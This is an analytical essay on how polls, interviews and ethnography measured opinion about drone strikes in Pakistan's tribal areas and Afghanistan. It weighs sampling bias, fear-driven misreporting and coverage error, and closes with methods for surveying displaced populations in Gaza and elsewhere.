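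Two other studies fit neither side. In February 2012 the Associated Press' *New light on Pakistani drone wars death toll* reported on interviews with about 80 villagers at the sites of ten of the deadliest strikes of the previous 18 months. The AP asked the villagers who had died, and they counted at least 194 dead, of whom 138 were militants and 56 were civilians or tribal police. One way they identified the militants was by the funerals, since militants usually took their own dead away. The investigation took nearly six months, according to PBS's *Study Suggests Majority of Those Killed in Pakistan Drone Strikes Are Militants*, which also quotes another reporter who had counted graves at strike sites but could still say "very little for certain".

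In *Predators and Peace*, Farooq, Lucas and Wolff (2020) asked why peace talks between Pakistan and the Taliban had failed. Talat Farooq surveyed 400 tribal respondents in two rounds, in June and September 2014, and conducted 30 interviews. In the survey, 54 per cent said strikes killed more civilians than terrorists, and 65 per cent did not think strikes were effective at disrupting terrorism. In a later handbook chapter, in *Living Under Drones* (not the law schools' report of the same title), Farooq calls the 400 respondents "tribesmen", so women were probably few or absent here too.

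| Study | Respondents | Who found them | Main subject of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law | 69 victims, relatives and witnesses, plus officials and experts | Mostly a charity that helps drone victims | Strikes and their effects on daily life |
| Amnesty International | Just over 60 survivors, relatives, residents, officials and militants | Amnesty, with local investigators | What happened in nine strikes |
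| Associated Press | About 80 villagers at ten strike sites | A reporter | Who died |
| Farooq and colleagues | 400 tribal respondents, plus 30 interviewees | Farooq, through local networks | Effects on security, tribal life and peace talks |
| Shah | 147 displaced adults, later 167 | Earlier respondents | Approval, accuracy and militant recruitment |
| Ansari | 116 people from all seven agencies | Ansari, seeking a mix of backgrounds | Approval and its reasons |

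### Fair's objections and Gibson's reply

Christine Fair, who taught security studies at Georgetown University, criticised the human rights reports in a 2014 Good Authority article, *Ethical and methodological issues in assessing drones' civilian impacts in Pakistan*. Gibson replied there for Reprieve a week later.

Fair's most damaging objection is about who chose the witnesses for *Living Under Drones*. Reprieve had proposed the study, its partner had found most of the victims, and both wanted the strikes to end. Fair suggested that witnesses who depended on the charities for their journey home might have said what the charities wanted to hear. Gibson answered that Reprieve had never hidden that it was an advocacy organisation, but this doesn't address how the charities' role affected the sample. Fair gives no example of a witness who felt pressured. Even if every witness spoke freely,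 though, the sample would be lopsided, because most of the people a charity for drone victims knows are victims.

Fair also argued that the researchers had looked for unusually bloody strikes and presented them as ordinary. Gibson conceded that the strikes "may be 'atypical'", and said nobody could know whether they were while the US government kept its records secret. That is a reasonable answer for an investigator documenting one attack, but it does not support general statements such as Gibson's claim that drones had turned North Waziristan into the world's largest prison.

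Fair was right that the reports gave very little space to residents who supported the strikes, and cited polls in which sizeable minorities of Pakistanis approved of them. Gibson replied that Fair had picked Pew's 2010 poll over its 2014 one, in which support was 3 per cent. But Pew's national samples are weak evidence about opinion in FATA, so neither poll could show how many supporters the researchers had missed. Fair was more careful elsewhere in the article, acknowledging that Pakistani advocates of drones might also be exaggerating their numbers.

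Fair and Gibson both claimed support from an Associated Press investigation. Fair used it to show that researchers could get to strike sites, and pointed out that nearly 90 per cent of the dead were militants if one attack was left out. Gibson wrote that it largely confirmed the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's estimate, based on news reports and testimony, that 20 to 30 per cent of the dead were civilians. Both readings fit the villagers' count, in which civilians and tribal police together made up 29 per cent of the dead. The attack that Fair's figure leaves out, on 17 March 2011, killed 38 of the 56 civilians and police, so the percentages depend heavily on whether it is included. Fair also praised the investigation as a model after criticising others for choosing extreme cases, although the Associated Press had deliberately chosen some of the deadliest strikes.

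Fair then questioned the physical evidence. Witnesses had brought missile fragments and photographs to the interviews, but no munitions expert had examined them for the law schools, and the Pakistani air force had also bombed the area. Its commander had reported more than 5,500 sorties in two years, compared with 379 American drone strikes in a decade. Forged medical papers were also easy to buy. Gibson did not respond to any of this. The objection matters a lot for determining whose aircraft killed a particular person, but much less for determining whether people were afraid.

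The dispute over Mamana Bibi was more technical. Her grandson Zubair Rehman, who was 12 when she died, told Amnesty that drones used to fly over the village in twos and threes. Fair replied that drones could not fly in formation, so the boy might have seen Pakistani jets. Fair also warned, reasonably, that children in general are suggestible witnesses. Gibson cited a CIA remark that there were so many drones over Pakistan that their operators argued over who would shoot. Gibson's argument is stronger here, because a child who says that drones flew in twos and threes may only mean that two or three were in the sky at once.

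Gibson's argument about noise is also stronger than Fair's. Fair reasoned that surveillance drones would be useless if people could hear them, and that they usually fly too high to be heard. Gibson quoted David Rohde, a New York Times reporter whom militants held captive in the tribal areas for months, who described the buzz of a distant propeller as a constant reminder of death. Even a supporter of the strikes told Ansari of seeing drones overhead every day for weeks.

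Finally, Fair objected that the reports blamed drones alone for distress that militants and the army had also caused. Gibson did not reply to this. The criticism is partly unfair to Amnesty, which quoted a resident who feared that a militant bomb would lead the army to fire mortars at the village. But the interviews could not show how much of a person's anxiety came from each source, and Farooq and colleagues later found that respondents ranked the army's operations as more damaging than drones.

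### What 79 per cent means

Shah's study drew a similar attack from the other side. Madiha Tahir and Mahvish Ahmad, then doctoral students at Columbia and Cambridge, noted that Shah admitted the sample was unrepresentative but then set its percentages beside those of opinion polls as if they were comparable. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reprinted the article as national news. Tahir and Ahmad had collected even more interviews about FATA themselves and had declined to draw numerical conclusions from them. They also rejected the choices such questions offer and the idea that a majority should settle matters of life and death.

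They also accused Shah of using the 2011 CAMP survey selectively. Shah had written that support was highest in North Waziristan without saying how low it was. By their reading, 0.2 per cent of people there thought strikes were always justified and 16.1 per cent thought they sometimes were. In South Waziristan, which had the second-highest number of strikes, 71.1 per cent said strikes were never justified. If living under drones made people favour them, opinion in South Waziristan should have been closer to opinion in North Waziristan.

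Shah replied that the study used snowball sampling because people in a war zone will not discuss drones with a stranger unless someone they trust introduces them. To keep one circle of friends from dominating the sample, Shah divided respondents by occupation and background and, for example, sought out both Islamist and Pashtun nationalist politicians. Shah used percentages only for readability, since "50 per cent" is easier to take in than "74 of 147". Shah gave CAMP's figure for support in North Waziristan as 21 per cent, counting the same two answers, "always" and "sometimes", as the critics had. A difference in grouping therefore does not explain the gap between their figures, and one side has probably misread the table.

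The defence of percentages would be stronger if Shah had made claims only about the respondents. But Shah also wrote in the 2016 article that "locals approve of drone attacks", a claim about a whole district. A sample that depends on referrals cannot support that claim, because nobody knows how much more likely supporters were than opponents to be included.

Even if the adults of North Waziristan were evenly split, Shah would have found 79 per cent support had supporters been a little under four times as likely as opponents to be recommended and agree to talk. This could easily happen if people recommend friends who think as they do. If true support was only 21 per cent, Shah's figure from CAMP, supporters would need to have been about fourteen times as likely to be interviewed. That seems too much for selection alone to explain, so some of the difference more plausibly comes from the wording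 of the question and from what happened between 2011 and 2015.

The interviewees' occupations also matter. Tribal elders were prominent in the sample, and they had unusually strong reasons to welcome attacks on the Taliban, which had murdered hundreds of elders. Ansari found some sympathy for al-Qaeda among poorer families, who may have been scarce among Shah's lawyers, reporters and party officials. Sorting people by profession gives a variety of views, but it does not make each profession's share of the sample match its share of the population.

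In *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?*, Shah (2018) dismissed much of the opposing evidence as anecdotal or driven by advocacy. In a review of the paper, Butt praised the interviews for including residents who favoured drones, a group scholars had largely ignored. Shah also spoke Pashto and needed no interpreter. Butt thought, however, that Shah had exaggerated the difference in quality between these interviews and the opposing evidence. Shah had criticised Reprieve for questioning FATA residents outside FATA, but had done the same. Shah had also warned that people tell pollsters what is safe or acceptable, and Butt replied that this could distort any in-person interview, including Shah's. Residents might well speak more favourably about American drones to an academic from an American university than to a lawyer for the drones' victims.

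### Harm, reasons and numbers

Whether a selective sample is a problem depends on what a researcher wants to know. One well-documented case is enough to establish that drones killed civilians, and it does not matter that a charity found the witnesses if other people confirm their accounts. The attack of 17 March 2011 is such a case. US officials said the group they hit had behaved like al-Qaeda-linked militants, and put the death toll at about half what villagers reported. The villagers said the missiles struck a council that was meeting to settle a mining dispute. The law schools and the Associated Press each collected accounts of such a gathering, and the drone programme's supporters in Ansari's study acknowledged the same attack.

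Interviews can also reveal harms that a body count leaves out and an outsider might not have guessed, such as drones stopping people from going to funerals. The testimony in *Living Under Drones* is good evidence that this happened, but it cannot show whether it happened to one family in ten or to nearly all of them. In the executive summary, the Stanford and NYU researchers write that the drones' presence "terrorizes men, women, and children" without saying how many, and readers can easily take this as a statement about everyone.

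Shah's and Ansari's long interviews are more useful than a poll for learning why people held their opinions. A respondent from South Waziristan told Ansari that drones made up for the helplessness of people who could not fight back against the Taliban. Shah's respondents compared the strikes with army offensives, which destroyed far more homes. These reasons deserve to be taken seriously even if only a minority held them. The law schools were unlikely to hear them often because they had sought out victims to interview.

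A person can report both harm and approval when the two are treated as separate questions. Almost a quarter of Shah's respondents said that drones harmed residents psychologically, and 79 per cent endorsed the strikes. These shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent, so at least a few people must have said both. More than a dozen respondents told Shah they were relatives of drone victims, and Shah reports that they wanted redress, not revenge. The law schools and Amnesty likewise recommended compensation and an official admission of what had happened.

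The date of an interview can also change the answer. Farooq and colleagues asked what had most damaged daily life and stability in FATA. In June 2014, 38 per cent said drones and 37 per cent said the Pakistani army's campaign. By September, after the army had begun its offensive in North Waziristan, 21 per cent said drones and 56 per cent said the army. Some of this shift comes from who was asked, because the September round included more people who had recently lost their homes. But the shift still helps to explain why Shah, who met displaced people a year later, found so many who preferred drones. The law schools had interviewed people in 2012, when strikes were more frequent and the offensive had not begun.

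The same survey contains a more dramatic result that is harder to trust. The share who thought strikes exposed the militants' vulnerability reportedly rose from 20 to 80 per cent, while the share who saw them mainly as a sign of the Pakistani government's duplicity fell from 62 to 38 per cent. The September figures add up to 118 per cent, which is impossible if these were alternative answers to one question. Respondents may have been able to choose more than one answer, or the 80 per cent may be a mistake.

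### The disagreements that remain

The studies still conflict over whether strikes produced militants. Approval of the strikes cannot settle this. Tahir and Ahmad pointed out that a few hundred recruits would be enough to sustain an armed group, and they could come from the fifth of Shah's respondents who did not endorse the strikes. Shah later had better evidence from an enlarged sample of 167. Most respondents said they knew, or knew of, someone in their clan or village with links to the militants, and none of them attributed those links to the loss of a relative to a drone. Shah argued that in a place with such close family ties, people would have heard of such cases.

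Shah's interviews are useful evidence against the idea that drones drove large numbers of local men into militancy, though a family with a son in the Taliban might not tell its neighbours why he joined. One elder who knew of nobody joining because of drones still told Shah it was possible. Farooq and colleagues heard the opposite from elders, politicians and army officers, many of whom described revenge as a duty, and 30 per cent of their survey respondents named a rise in terrorism as the main effect of the strikes. But these were mostly opinions about what other people would do, and the researchers called their own evidence circumstantial. They thought both sets of interviews might accurately reflect what different parts of Pakistani society believed.

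Farooq's and Shah's findings also directly contradict each other on whom drones killed. In Farooq's survey, 54 per cent said drones killed more civilians than terrorists. Only a year or so later, 56 per cent of Shah's respondents said drones seldom killed non-militants. Both figures measure how common a belief was, so separating harm from approval does not reconcile them. The villagers' count for the Associated Press is closer to the belief Shah recorded, but it covers only ten strikes, and the results of others may have differed.

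The studies may have disagreed partly because people had different ideas of who was a civilian. Over two thirds of Shah's respondents said that most of the non-militants who died were known sympathisers or collaborators. In April 2011, a strike on a militant commander's compound in the village of Hasan Khel killed 20 militants and two women and three children from the commander's family. Villagers gave the women and children a funeral and counted them as civilians. But a resident who blamed the whole household for sheltering fighters could have known all this and still told an interviewer that drones rarely killed the innocent.

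## What does ethnography show that a poll question leaves out?

Ethnographers study how people live and make sense of their lives by spending a long time with them, watching and listening. People can raise subjects that no questionnaire would have included. Ideally the ethnographer lives among them, but hardly any outsider could do that in the tribal areas, so researchers worked with displaced families, local journalists and travellers, or left the fieldwork to local colleagues.

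Madiha Tahir, one of the two critics of Shah's study, worked in this way, at first as a journalist. When Gottinger interviewed her for *Life Under Drones in Pakistan* (2013), she could not enter North Waziristan. She said she went instead to Bannu, a town near the district's edge, where people from North Waziristan came by day to shop and do business.

### The journey from Laarh

Tahir (2016), in *The Ground Was Always in Play*, describes how Mir Azad Khan travelled about 500 kilometres by car, bus and foot to Islamabad to tell her about a drone strike. In July 2015 two of his cousins drove to a doctor's house to collect ripe apricots, and stopped on the way to pray. A drone hit their car after they had picked up the fruit. When Mir Azad saw the wreck, burnt apricots and their stones lay under the dead men's feet.

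Mir Azad's village, Laarh, is just inside Afghanistan, but he carried a Pakistani identity card because a border agreed in 1893 had split his tribe. A poll of villages in FATA could not have included him. Yet the Pakistani army's 2014 offensive in North Waziristan affected villages like his. Some of the people it drove out, including militants, fled there, and the drones followed. Tahir leaves open whether the two militaries coordinated this.

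At the border crossing, officials gave Mir Azad a numbered slip of paper and told him it would serve as his identification until he reached Islamabad. The shortest route ran through South Waziristan, but his card tied him to his clan's land in North Waziristan, so he took a longer one. Tahir later asked another traveller, Ali Khan, whether people from the border villages needed a permit to cross South Waziristan. Khan said they did, but then said it was "not that necessary", because a person could bribe a soldier, take a mountain path or plead to be let through this once. A survey would have had to record his answer as yes, no or don't know, and any of these would have been misleading, because whether a person needed a permit in practice depended on the road and the soldier.

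### Drones among other dangers

Pollsters who ask about drones assume that people can judge them separately from the other threats they face. In 2004 the Pakistani state blockaded Wana, in South Waziristan, to make residents fight the militants and hand some of them over. A drone killed one of the wanted men, Nek Mohammad, that June, but Tahir recounts that the blockade went on for weeks afterward. A shopkeeper in Wana could hardly have separated the effects of the strike from those of the blockade. In The Nation's *Pakistan's Neocolonial War*, a reporter describes a displaced nine-year-old girl who ran to the same shelter from both army jets and American drones.

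Malik Said Rahman, an elder from North Waziristan, told a reporter for The Nation's *In Pakistan's Tribal Areas, Collective Punishment Is the Law of the Land* that Taliban fighters had forced him to rent them a room. Local officials said nobody could make the tenants leave. He then fled, afraid that a drone might target him or that the army might arrest him for helping the Taliban. A yes or no to a poll question about whether he opposed drone strikes would have left out the tenants, the officials and the threat of arrest.

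Because of informers, people felt the same fear at home. In an interview with Touhouliotis and Sogn in *The Military Present*, Tahir described a father and sons who no longer dared to talk openly to one another. The sons feared that their father would report them to the political agent as militants, and he feared that they would have him killed as a government man. The wife of one of the sons carried messages between them. An interviewer questioning any of these men at home would have had to consider who else was listening.

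Tahir also met a man who at first avoided a family he later married into, because a drone had hit their house and he assumed that they must have been involved with the Taliban. People who infer a household's guilt from a strike can believe that drones hit militants without knowing anything about the dead. Some of the residents who told pollsters and interviewers that the strikes were accurate may have reasoned this way, though one man's reaction cannot show how many. Tahir adds that the army did so much damage that drones looked precise by comparison.

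Ethnographic evidence is usually hard to check. Tahir heard the story of the father and sons from others, and gives no place or date for it. Shah complained that Tahir's 2013 film, *Wounds of Waziristan*, relied almost entirely on two people who said they were victims of drones, and that it ignored residents who disagreed with them. The small number would matter less if readers knew how Tahir chose the two. An ethnographer decides which of many conversations to publish, and nobody else can see the rest. Such stories, like the testimony in *Living Under Drones*, cannot show how common an experience was.

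Tahir distrusts research that begins with numbers. She criticises Fotini Christia, a political scientist at MIT, who studied the phone records of 10 million Yemenis and found that calls rose near the site of a drone strike but that the increase did not spread across the country. Tahir points out that Christia's work belonged to a project affiliated with the US Army Research Office, which wanted to predict and ultimately control "socio-political phenomena". That affiliation is a good reason to ask what the army would do with the results, but it does not make them false. Phone records can show whether a strike set off calls across a country, which Mir Azad could not have known, but not what the callers said or what the strike meant to them.

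### Fieldwork in Nangarhar

*Drones, Afghanistan and Beyond* reports more systematic fieldwork from Nangarhar, an Afghan province that borders the tribal areas. In September and October 2015, Afghan researchers from a Kabul organisation interviewed 37 men, 15 from Lal Pur district and 22 from Nazian. Twenty-two of the men were subsistence farmers and 11 were maliks, the chiefs who represent a village to the government. The researchers judged that custom and security prevented them from interviewing women. They spoke to each man alone, typically for 30 to 45 minutes, and sometimes met him outside his district.

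The study calls its six weeks of interviews ethnographic, which stretches the term. But the fieldworkers already knew the area, covered topics in whatever order suited the conversation, and asked open questions about what drones had changed.

All 37 men had seen drones, and 25 had witnessed a strike or reached the site within about an hour. One described a wounded man who called for help until morning. People feared another missile, so nobody went to him, and by daylight he was dead. Three men said that people had stopped herding and other work in the mountains because they needed guns there against predators, and a drone operator might mistake an armed herdsman for a Taliban fighter.

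Pashtun custom obliges a household to feed and shelter visitors, and armed groups took advantage of this. One malik explained that a family might die in a drone strike if they sat with the Taliban, or be killed as American spies if they refused. After strikes, the Taliban also made villagers take the wounded to hospital or bring back the dead, and accused those who refused of spying. None of the 37 men supported the insurgents' political aims, but anyone watching from above could easily have mistaken villagers entertaining fighters and carrying their bodies for supporters.

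The study's most important finding is that a drone strike could kill a militant and still weaken the local institutions that had resisted militants. The two districts belong to the Mohmand and Shinwari tribes, which had often worked with the government in Kabul, and whose maliks and jirgas had helped to keep militants out. By 2015 families held smaller weddings and funerals, several elders had moved away, and maliks in both districts said that drone activity had stopped them from holding or attending jirgas. A malik's standing depends on getting results from outside authorities, but the maliks could get almost nothing from them on drones, not even information. Most of the mullahs whom the men had heard on the subject condemned the strikes, and the elders now had less authority to counter a call to jihad.

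Thirteen of the men also saw a benefit, saying that drones disrupted the armed groups by frightening them. One man in Nazian said "we should thank drones", because fighters of the local Islamic State branch feared nothing else. He also said that after any sudden blast, these fighters and the Taliban would behead villagers as spies. A poll might have counted him as a supporter or an opponent of drones, and either label would have left out part of his view.

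The researchers conclude that drones did more harm than good in these districts. They may be right, but without a similar district that had no drones, they cannot fully separate the effect of drones from that of the militants, who were threatening the same elders. The interviewers asked about drones, so the men talked about what drones had done, and nearly a third of the men were maliks, who had their own reasons to regret the decline of maliks. But the Mohmand and Shinwari are old rivals and gave very similar accounts, so one tribe's grievance probably does not explain the result.

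### Why public statements are hard to read

Terrorism Monitor's *Drone Attacks* reports that a researcher from FATA interviewed 15 students from Waziristan in late 2009, each from a different village and university. The students blamed the militants for ruining the jirga and killing tribal leaders, and most welcomed the drone strikes. Thirteen did not fully accept that the strikes violated Pakistan's sovereignty, because they thought the state had already surrendered the area to the militants.

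None of the people interviewed would let the researcher record the conversation. They said that militants were killing civilians every day on suspicion of spying for the United States and leaving warning notes with the mutilated bodies. People had to condemn the drones in public to avoid suspicion. When asked why he was so guarded, one student described having drones above him and a Taliban knife beneath, and asked, "how can you speak out the truth?"

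The informers that the militants feared did exist. According to The Nation, Pakistan's military intelligence agency hired hundreds of local people, including children, to track targets, and passed information to the CIA. But villagers could not prove that they were not informers. A man in Nangarhar said that the Taliban had killed several people over a rumour that spies were slipping chips into fighters' pockets. The fear of being accused also made evidence scarce. Mir Azad had brought a phone video of the crater where his cousins died, but Tahir explains that such footage was rare, partly because anyone who filmed might look like an informer.

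Where fear leads most supporters of drone strikes to condemn them in public, condemnation is weak evidence of opposition and no evidence of secret support. Suppose, for illustration, that half the people in a village support the strikes. In public, 95 per cent of the opponents condemn the strikes, and so do 80 per cent of the supporters, out of fear. A villager who condemns the strikes then has a 54 per cent chance of being an opponent, compared with 50 per cent before he spoke. People would say much the same things in public if everyone in the village sincerely hated drones.

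Fear could also make people voice approval they didn't feel. The state punished whole clans for sheltering militants, so a resident talking to anyone with official connections had reason to sound pleased when militants died. The students' private approval is more believable than a speech in the bazaar, since they could have been killed for expressing it. But they were only 15 university students, and a farmer who had lost a brother to a missile might have been just as frank in private and told the researcher the opposite.

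### The choice between drones and the army

Tahir and Ahmad object to the questions themselves. People in Waziristan suffered from militants, the Pakistani army and American drones all at once, and researchers responded by offering them "macabre" choices between being killed by the army or by drones. Tahir and Ahmad doubt that any answer would have changed American policy, and conclude that the polls were used to claim local approval for the bombing.

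Shah replied that this denies "an already marginalized population their agency". Shah argued that residents caught between the army and the militants were entitled to weigh harms and benefits, and that if many preferred drones to artillery, researchers had no right to question it. Shah added that a social scientist can explain what is, but not what ought to be.

Shah is right that residents made this comparison without a pollster suggesting it. The students in 2009 compared the drones with army operations that had destroyed thousands of houses without hurting any important militant. The man in Nazian who was thankful for drones was answering an open question. Refusing to record such views because the alternatives are terrible would leave out something that people under fire had thought hard about. These views could also matter in practice if a commander were going to use either a drone or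 an artillery barrage and had to choose between them.

Shah goes too far, however, in saying that researchers may not question a preference. The residents did not choose the options, so a researcher can ask a man who prefers drones to shelling what he would choose if he could have neither, without insulting his agency. The elders had answers to that question. Rahman wanted the same laws as the rest of Pakistan. At a jirga in 2006, Kabul Sher Afridi, an elder from Khyber, asked President Pervez Musharraf to tell the tribes who the enemy was "so we can fight them", because soldiers were waving the Taliban through checkpoints where they stopped everyone else.

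Tahir and Ahmad's suspicion about how governments use polls is a separate matter from accuracy, because a government can misuse an accurate answer. Their objection applies most strongly to a survey that asks only about ways of being bombed, and less to an open interview or a questionnaire that also asks about courts, jobs and going home.

### Protests against Pakistan's own drones

Nobody has documented an American strike in Pakistan since mid-2018, according to New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025). Pakistan's own forces now fly armed drones there. Respondents to the 2010 tribal areas poll had split almost evenly on that idea. Amnesty International's *Recurrent drone strikes in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa signal alarming disregard for civilian life* (2025) counts at least four strikes that killed or injured civilians in the province between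 March and June 2025. One of them killed at least 11 people in Mardan district on 29 March, and the provincial government acknowledged civilian casualties.

On 19 May 2025 a suspected drone strike killed four children of one family in the village of Hurmuz, near Mir Ali in North Waziristan. Residents laid the bodies on a main road and thousands joined the protest, according to an AP report in The Week, *Thousands protest after suspected drone strike kills 4 children in Pakistan* (2025). "We are not blaming anyone, but we want justice," said a local elder, Mufti Baitullah, who asked the government to say who had killed the children. He may have meant literally that he blamed no one, since both the security forces and the Pakistani Taliban use drones, according to Pajhwok's *Waziristan drone strike kills 4 children, sparks protest* (2025), but it was also the safest thing to say. The army denied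 responsibility and blamed the Taliban.

The protesters stayed for at least a week. They demanded a judicial inquiry, punishment of the culprits, help for the family and "a complete end to drone attacks", according to Dawn's *Mir Ali protest continues, locals say will march towards Islamabad* (2025). They also said the authorities had cut off phone and internet service across the district.

The residents had written these demands themselves, without a pollster's list of options. Dawn's *Sit-in continues against Mirali quadcopter strike* (2025) reports that women took part, whereas the 2010 pollsters could interview only men in North Waziristan. In 2009 the students had described condemning drones as protection against the Taliban. The 2025 protesters condemned them beside an army base, where doing so could bring trouble with the state, so fear of the militants explains their statements less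 well. But a crowd grieving for four children is not a representative sample of the district, and its anger does not show that the people who wanted Pakistani drones in 2010 had changed their minds.

Residents often cannot tell who is attacking them. Pakistan Today's *PTI Condemns Quadcopter Attack Kills Three Girls in Wazirist* (2026) reported that a suspected quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, killed three girls in Lower South Waziristan in July 2026, and that an opposition party called for a transparent investigation. Two days later, Seemab's *One killed, four injured in Bannu quadcopter attack* (2026) quoted a police commander as saying that militants had turned their drones on civilians after police foiled attacks on officers. A survey question about "drone strikes" in these districts today would have to specify whose drones it meant.

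Other residents have protested about losing their homes. In early July 2026, families displaced from the Tirah valley, in the former Khyber Agency, reached the 150th day of a sit-in, while officials were hoping a jirga planned for 10 July would help (Afridi, 2026, *Tirah sit-in reaches 150-day milestone*). In mid-September, the families were still waiting for permission to return and were also demanding compensation and rehabilitation (Afridi, 2026, *Tirah families await return after 255 days*).

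On 22 November 2026, two successive drone attacks on a peace jirga in Bannu injured ten people (Nasruminallah, 2026, *Two successive drone attacks hit Bannu peace jirga, injuring 10*). Eleven years earlier, the men in Nangarhar had told interviewers that they were avoiding large gatherings for fear of drone strikes.

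## How can people who are displaced, watched or afraid be surveyed honestly?

Coverage error, non-response and misreporting all have partial remedies, but these usually reduce precision or cost money, and sometimes put people at risk. Before choosing a remedy, it helps to work out how large an error would have to be to change the result.

### How wrong could the 2010 tribal areas poll have been?

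The poll by the New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow approached 1,294 people. Of these, 215 supported American drone strikes, 754 opposed them, 31 gave no opinion and 294 refused the whole interview. Even if all 325 people in the last two groups supported the strikes, supporters would still be a minority, at 41.7 per cent (540 of 1,294). If none of them did, support would be 16.6 per cent (215 of 1,294). These limits assume that everyone who answered did so sincerely and that the people approached resembled the rest of the population. They also leave out any houses where nobody came to the door, because the pollsters reported only refusals.

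Misreporting could have distorted the results more. For half of the 1,000 respondents to be supporters, 285 of the 754 stated opponents, or 38 per cent, would have had to hide their support. The share would be higher if some opponents had posed as supporters. That much concealment is imaginable around Miranshah, where the Taliban were killing suspected informers, but it seems a lot to assume for all seven agencies.

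The effect of coverage error depends on how many people the survey excluded and what they thought. Suppose a share *w* of the population had no chance of selection, and a share *s* of those people supported the strikes. Overall support is then (1 − *w*) × 21.5% + *w* × *s*. If half the population was excluded, *s* must be about 79 per cent for overall support to reach 50 per cent. If less than 36 per cent was excluded, even unanimous support among them would not produce a majority.

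The published figures allow a rough estimate of the size of one missing group, the women of North and South Waziristan. If interviewers in the other five agencies spoke to equal numbers of men and women (365 of each), about 730 interviews came from those agencies and about 270 from the Waziristans. Each agency's share of the villages matched its share of the population, so Waziristan's women made up some 13 or 14 per cent of FATA's population. Coverage error alone could hide a majority in favour of the strikes only if displaced people made up at least another 22 per cent and everyone missing supported the strikes, which is very unlikely for FATA as a whole.

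An even split is less unlikely in Waziristan, where the poll missed the women, about half the adults, as well as the displaced Mehsuds. If the men there had answered as the whole sample did, support from 79 per cent of the women would have produced an even split. A proper calculation would need separate figures for these men.

The errors could also have added up. Suppose a quarter of the stated opponents were hiding their support, half of those who gave no answer were supporters, and the survey missed 30 per cent of the population, who favoured the strikes by seven to three. Overall support would then be just under 52 per cent. There is no evidence that the errors were this large or were all in the same direction. But fear of the Taliban could cause both refusals and false answers, so Taj's objections are stronger together than separately.

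Chance error was also larger than the published margin of 3 points, which would be right for 1,000 people drawn one by one from the whole population. Interviewers instead spoke to about 8.3 people in each of 120 villages. Neighbours tend to think alike, so the eighth interview in a village adds less information than the first. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of interviews per village and *r* measures how alike answers are within a village, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (complete agreement).

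With *r* at 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1.73 and the margin of error by its square root, 1.32. A margin of 3.1 points becomes 4.1, and the 1,000 interviews carry about as much information as 580 independent ones. The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and people in the same village may have agreed more than that about drones, since exposure to drones varied so much from place to place. If *r* were 0.3, the margin would be 5.5 points. Neither margin is large enough to cast doubt on a result of more than three to one, but both would matter in comparing one agency with another.

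### Finding people who have moved

A satellite image can be only a few weeks old, unlike the old census that the 2010 pollsters used. To build a sampling frame from an image, researchers divide the territory into a grid and use the visible buildings to estimate how many people live in each square. They then select squares at random, with populous squares more likely to be chosen, and pick buildings within each one. Interviewers find the buildings by GPS.

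This would have shown the pollsters new settlements that the census missed. It would have helped less in upper Orakzai, where houses that looked intact from above might have been empty. Interviewers can record that a house is empty, but not where the family went. In Waziristan, an interviewer carrying aerial pictures of people's homes would also have looked like a spy.

*Public Opinion Poll No (96)* (2025), by the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research (PCPSR or PSR) in Ramallah, describes how interviewers surveyed people at 44 places in Gaza in October 2025. Twenty-three were pre-war census areas, most of them destroyed, where interviewers found people in their old homes or in tents among the rubble. To reach people from Rafah and other places they could not enter, interviewers went to six shelters in buildings and 15 in tents.

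The institute ran a larger survey the same month with the Arab Barometer, a regional polling project. According to PCPSR's *Report III* (2026), interviewers questioned 855 people in 33 census areas and 47 shelters in Gaza. The researchers picked the shelters by systematic random selection, which normally means starting at a random point on a list and taking every *n*th entry. They set quotas so that people from destroyed or occupied areas would have their share of the sample. Of the respondents, 85 per cent had fled at least once, and 70 per cent of those had fled three times or more, so even a perfect list of pre-war addresses would have been little use for finding them.

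This method uses people in shelters to represent everyone from the places that interviewers cannot enter. A family from Rafah that rented a room or left Gaza may have had no chance of selection. The problem has continued since the ceasefire. Interviewers for PSR's *Public Opinion Poll No (97)* (2026), from August 2026, still worked only outside the zone that the Israeli army held behind the so-called Yellow Line. The Norwegian Refugee Council (2026) also describes a June survey of 1,951 Gaza households that covered only accessible areas.

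Gallup, the American polling company, excluded all of Gaza from its survey because of the danger. Its *Palestine 2024 Methodology* discloses this and puts the survey's total exclusions at about 41 per cent of the Palestinian population. Weighting the West Bank answers could not recover what Gazans thought. PCPSR's sampling of shelters is an imperfect substitute for sampling Rafah, but it is much better than leaving Gaza out.

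The difficulty of working in such places also keeps samples small. PSR's published margin of error of 3.5 points in August 2026 is for all 1,270 respondents, and it is wide enough to suggest that the institute allowed for clustering. Only 440 of them lived in Gaza, ten in each of 44 places. With the same assumed resemblance of 0.1 between neighbours, the margin for Gaza alone is about 6 points. The poll found that a third of Gazans supported Hamas, but sampling error alone means the true share could easily have been anywhere from 27 to 39 per cent.

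Researchers can use phone panels to keep surveying people who are displaced. They collect numbers while they can still meet people, then call the same people every few weeks wherever they have gone. The World Bank's Listening to Displaced People Survey did this with Malians who had fled the fighting in the north of their country. With a panel, researchers can tell whether people's views have changed or only the sample has, which was not possible with Farooq's two rounds in 2014. Researchers might have been able to set up a panel in FATA, since 84.5 per cent of the 2010 respondents said they would take part in another survey.

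However, panels lose members over time. If 5 per cent of the remaining members drop out each month, a panel of 1,000 has about 540 left after a year, and the people who stop answering may be the ones whose lives have got worse. In October 2025, only 45 per cent of PCPSR's Gaza respondents had an internet or mobile connection where they were living, and 9 per cent had electricity. Phones are also easy to monitor, and after SKYNET a resident of Waziristan would have had good reason to avoid regular calls from an unknown number.

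Pollsters can also dial phone numbers at random, as the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology does in Ukraine. This reaches people who have moved within the country, but the institute leaves out people in occupied territory and refugees abroad.

### When no list exists

Displaced people scattered through a large city may not be on any list, but they often know one another. Shah and Yousaf recruited participants through these contacts, a method called snowball sampling. Respondent-driven sampling, which the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced in 1997, starts the same way but adds rules and records that let researchers correct the result.

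Researchers choose a few members of the group as first respondents and give each one a small set of numbered coupons, often three, to pass on to other members. Anyone who brings in a coupon can take part and receives coupons to pass on in turn. Limiting the coupons stops one well-connected person from filling the sample with friends, and numbering them lets researchers trace who recruited whom. People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so researchers also ask all respondents how many members of the group they know and give less weight to answers from those who know more.

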